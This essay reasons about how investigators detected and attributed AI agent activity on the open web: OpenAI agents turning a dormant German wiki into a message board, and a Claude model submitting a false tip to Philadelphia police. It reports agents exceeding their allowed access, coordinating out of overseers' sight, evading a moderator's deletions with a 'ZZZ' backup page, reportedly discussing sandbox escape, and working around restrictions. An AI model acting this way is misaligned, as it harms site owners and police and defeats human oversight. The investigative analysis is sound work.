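DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In late August 2026, four researchers searching the internet for unauthorised AI agents discovered that it had recently become very busy. They published their findings on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026), reporting about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts appeared under 3,700 names over six weeks.

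The agents' first successful edit was on 24 May, but the large increase came on 16 June. Willison puts the number of edits over the following week at about 13,000, which would have taken 6,500 years at the old rate. A change this large is clear without a statistical test, whereas the structural-break tests that economists ran on German petrol prices left doubt about whether a given station had changed at all.

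By itself, though, the jump shows only that somebody or something had started editing the wiki. Thirteen thousand edits in a week is one every 47 seconds. People typing by hand are unlikely to have kept up that rate, which suggests that software made the edits, but a short script could do it easily. A spam campaign would also explain the jump, and spam is common on neglected sites that let anyone edit. A jump of this size is about as likely under either explanation as it is with an AI agent, so it is almost no evidence for an AI agent over either one.

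The first person to notice the agents' posts also took them for spam. According to Willison, a human moderator found the early posts on 2 June and cleaned them up. This was a reasonable judgement at the time, because the agents had begun by posting lists of links, which look like advertising on an abandoned wiki even to someone who reads them.

A test of posting intervals, like Li's on Moltbook, would not have settled the matter, because Li needed at least five posts per name and these names averaged fewer.

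### The text, the names and the visitors

From 16 June, the agents wrote to each other directly, and their messages were much better evidence of what they were than the number of edits. They asked for answers, pooled results and referred to each other as agents. Their questions concerned obscure statistics and usually came in rounds of five. In one case, they believed they had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, followed by a break of 43 minutes and 30 seconds before the next. One would expect such messages from AI models taking a timed test, and a spammer has no obvious reason to write them.

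The moderator then accidentally produced the kind of evidence that an outside investigator usually has to wait for. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and on 19 June an agent noticed the pattern, warned the others and gave them the address of a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. A script could have done this only if its programmer had foreseen alphabetical deletion. A person watching the site could have done it, but would also have had to keep up thousands of posts about timed questions.

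These messages are process records, even though the agents left them on a public website. The edit counts, which are outcome data, contained none of this information. Most outcomes come without a transcript, so the wiki is an unusually favourable case.

The text was strong evidence that agents were involved but weaker evidence that they were OpenAI's. About half of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone can choose such a name, including a prankster or another company's model. OpenAI also sells access to its models, so even an OpenAI model might have been working for a customer.

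Network addresses helped narrow down the source of the activity. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that much of it came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other organisations also use Azure, so this would be weak evidence on its own.

Visits from people reading the wiki were more informative than the agents' edits. Von Arx and colleagues found that addresses related to OpenAI first visited on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June and returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 addresses related to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had discovered the message board and probably shut the agents down.

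The timing of the stop is only suggestive. If the first visit and the end of the editing had each fallen on a random day in a 30-day period, independently, the editing would have ended on the day of the visit or the day after about 7% of the time. The agents' task might also have been due to finish that week.

The visits are harder to dismiss, because nobody had yet published anything about DseWiki, and 33 addresses connected with one American company would not normally turn up on a dormant German wiki on the same day. An investigator still has to check what sort of visits they were. OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT may open a web page when a user asks it a question, so a visit from OpenAI's systems can originate with anyone who uses ChatGPT. Von Arx and colleagues attributed the visits they counted to individuals at the company. Staff might conceivably have been investigating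 impostors who used OpenAI's name, but together with the text and the names, the visits made OpenAI by far the most likely operator.

### OpenAI's confirmation

The inference was correct. On 4 September, an OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, but said the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company called the episode the "wiki incident" and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

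Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not reveal when it learned of the incident. Seetharaman and Satter's unnamed sources said officials had known for weeks. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

OpenAI admitted running the agents, but other questions remain open. The 3,700 names may belong to fewer agents, because one agent could use several names. Von Arx and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. They thought the task was to look up information on the web, whereas Ars Technica described it as probably a test of hacking ability. The questions about statistics fit a lookup task better. Von Arx and colleagues noted that OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning would probably reveal much more about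 the agents' motives.

### The search for more sites

Because the DseWiki posts could be downloaded, other people could look for similar traces elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that within hours Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites the original report had not mentioned. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers soon linked at least 14 websites to likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds consisted of a handful of posts. Many had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

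Other investigators reached different totals. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed six sets of findings. One researcher counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Everyone Satter and Seetharaman spoke to agreed that there were more than ten, and most identified the same core set. They could not verify every claim. The agreement is reassuring, but the six investigations started from the same published posts, so they could share the same mistakes.

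The search effectively covered the whole internet, so even a rare coincidence could produce many false positives. Suppose volunteers search 100,000 old websites, the agents wrote on 20 of them, and the search finds all 20. If a clue also appears on one in 1,000 innocent sites, the search will flag about 100 innocent sites, and only about 17% of all flags will be correct. If the clue appears on one in 100,000 innocent sites, about 95% will be correct.

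The volunteers' clues varied in how much they narrowed the search. Some volunteers found identical strings of data on DseWiki and another site at around the same time, which is very unlikely by chance if the strings are long. Others matched usernames or looked for posts about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. An Azure address would hardly narrow the search.

Researchers made several of the better finds by combining clues, and Nolan (2026) describes some of these in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. A chemistry wiki received close to 30 edits between May and July, which included links to help other agents. On simple text-sharing sites, researchers found more than 100 messages in which agents worked together on a task about Iowa cancer statistics.

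A flag can correctly identify an AI agent but wrongly attribute it to OpenAI. Other developers presumably also ask their models to look up public statistics, and their agents might leave similar notes. The volunteers could read what an agent had posted, but they usually lacked the visitor records that had helped identify OpenAI on DseWiki.

Once the report was published on 4 September, anyone could copy a few of the agents' phrases onto an open wiki, sign them with a plausible name and wait for a volunteer to find them. The best protection is the site's own edit history, if it shows that a post predates the report. A post dated afterwards is much weaker evidence, however closely it resembles the originals, because a good fake would also resemble them.

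The screen must also have missed some sites. The wikis had kept only edits above a certain length, and some deleted pages are unrecoverable. Von Arx told Satter and Seetharaman, "We have no idea how much is out there".

OpenAI could have resolved many of these cases from its own logs. When Axios published its report, the company had acknowledged only the German wiki. It did not directly answer Satter and Seetharaman's questions about the number of sites, but said its wider review had found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

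### The false tip in Philadelphia

In the third incident, neither the victim nor any outside researcher suspected an AI agent. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic detected and reported its model's involvement about two months later.

Anthropic described the wider problem on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's October report, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, covers a police complaint that the two-month delay was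 "unacceptable".

The complete outcome was a single false tip, which gave the police almost nothing to analyse. One message has no posting intervals, no structural break and no correlation with anything else. A person could have sent it as a joke, out of malice or by mistake. Fixed-rule software, such as an ordinary spam program, could have filled in the web form, and so could an autonomous agent.

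Testing the text for signs of AI would not have helped much. If agents send very few of the junk tips that police receive, most of a detector's flags would be wrong. Even a perfect detector of AI text could not distinguish an agent's tip from one that a person wrote with a chatbot.

Marking the tip as spam was probably right, since it kept the murder detectives from wasting time on a false lead. But it also removed any reason to ask where the tip had come from. DseWiki's moderator had done much the same on 2 June, but the agents there posted thousands more messages and eventually revealed themselves. In Philadelphia there was only one message.

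The police know about this tip because Anthropic searched its own records and told them. If other agents have sent similar messages and their developers have not looked for them, or found them and told no one, those messages are presumably still in spam folders.
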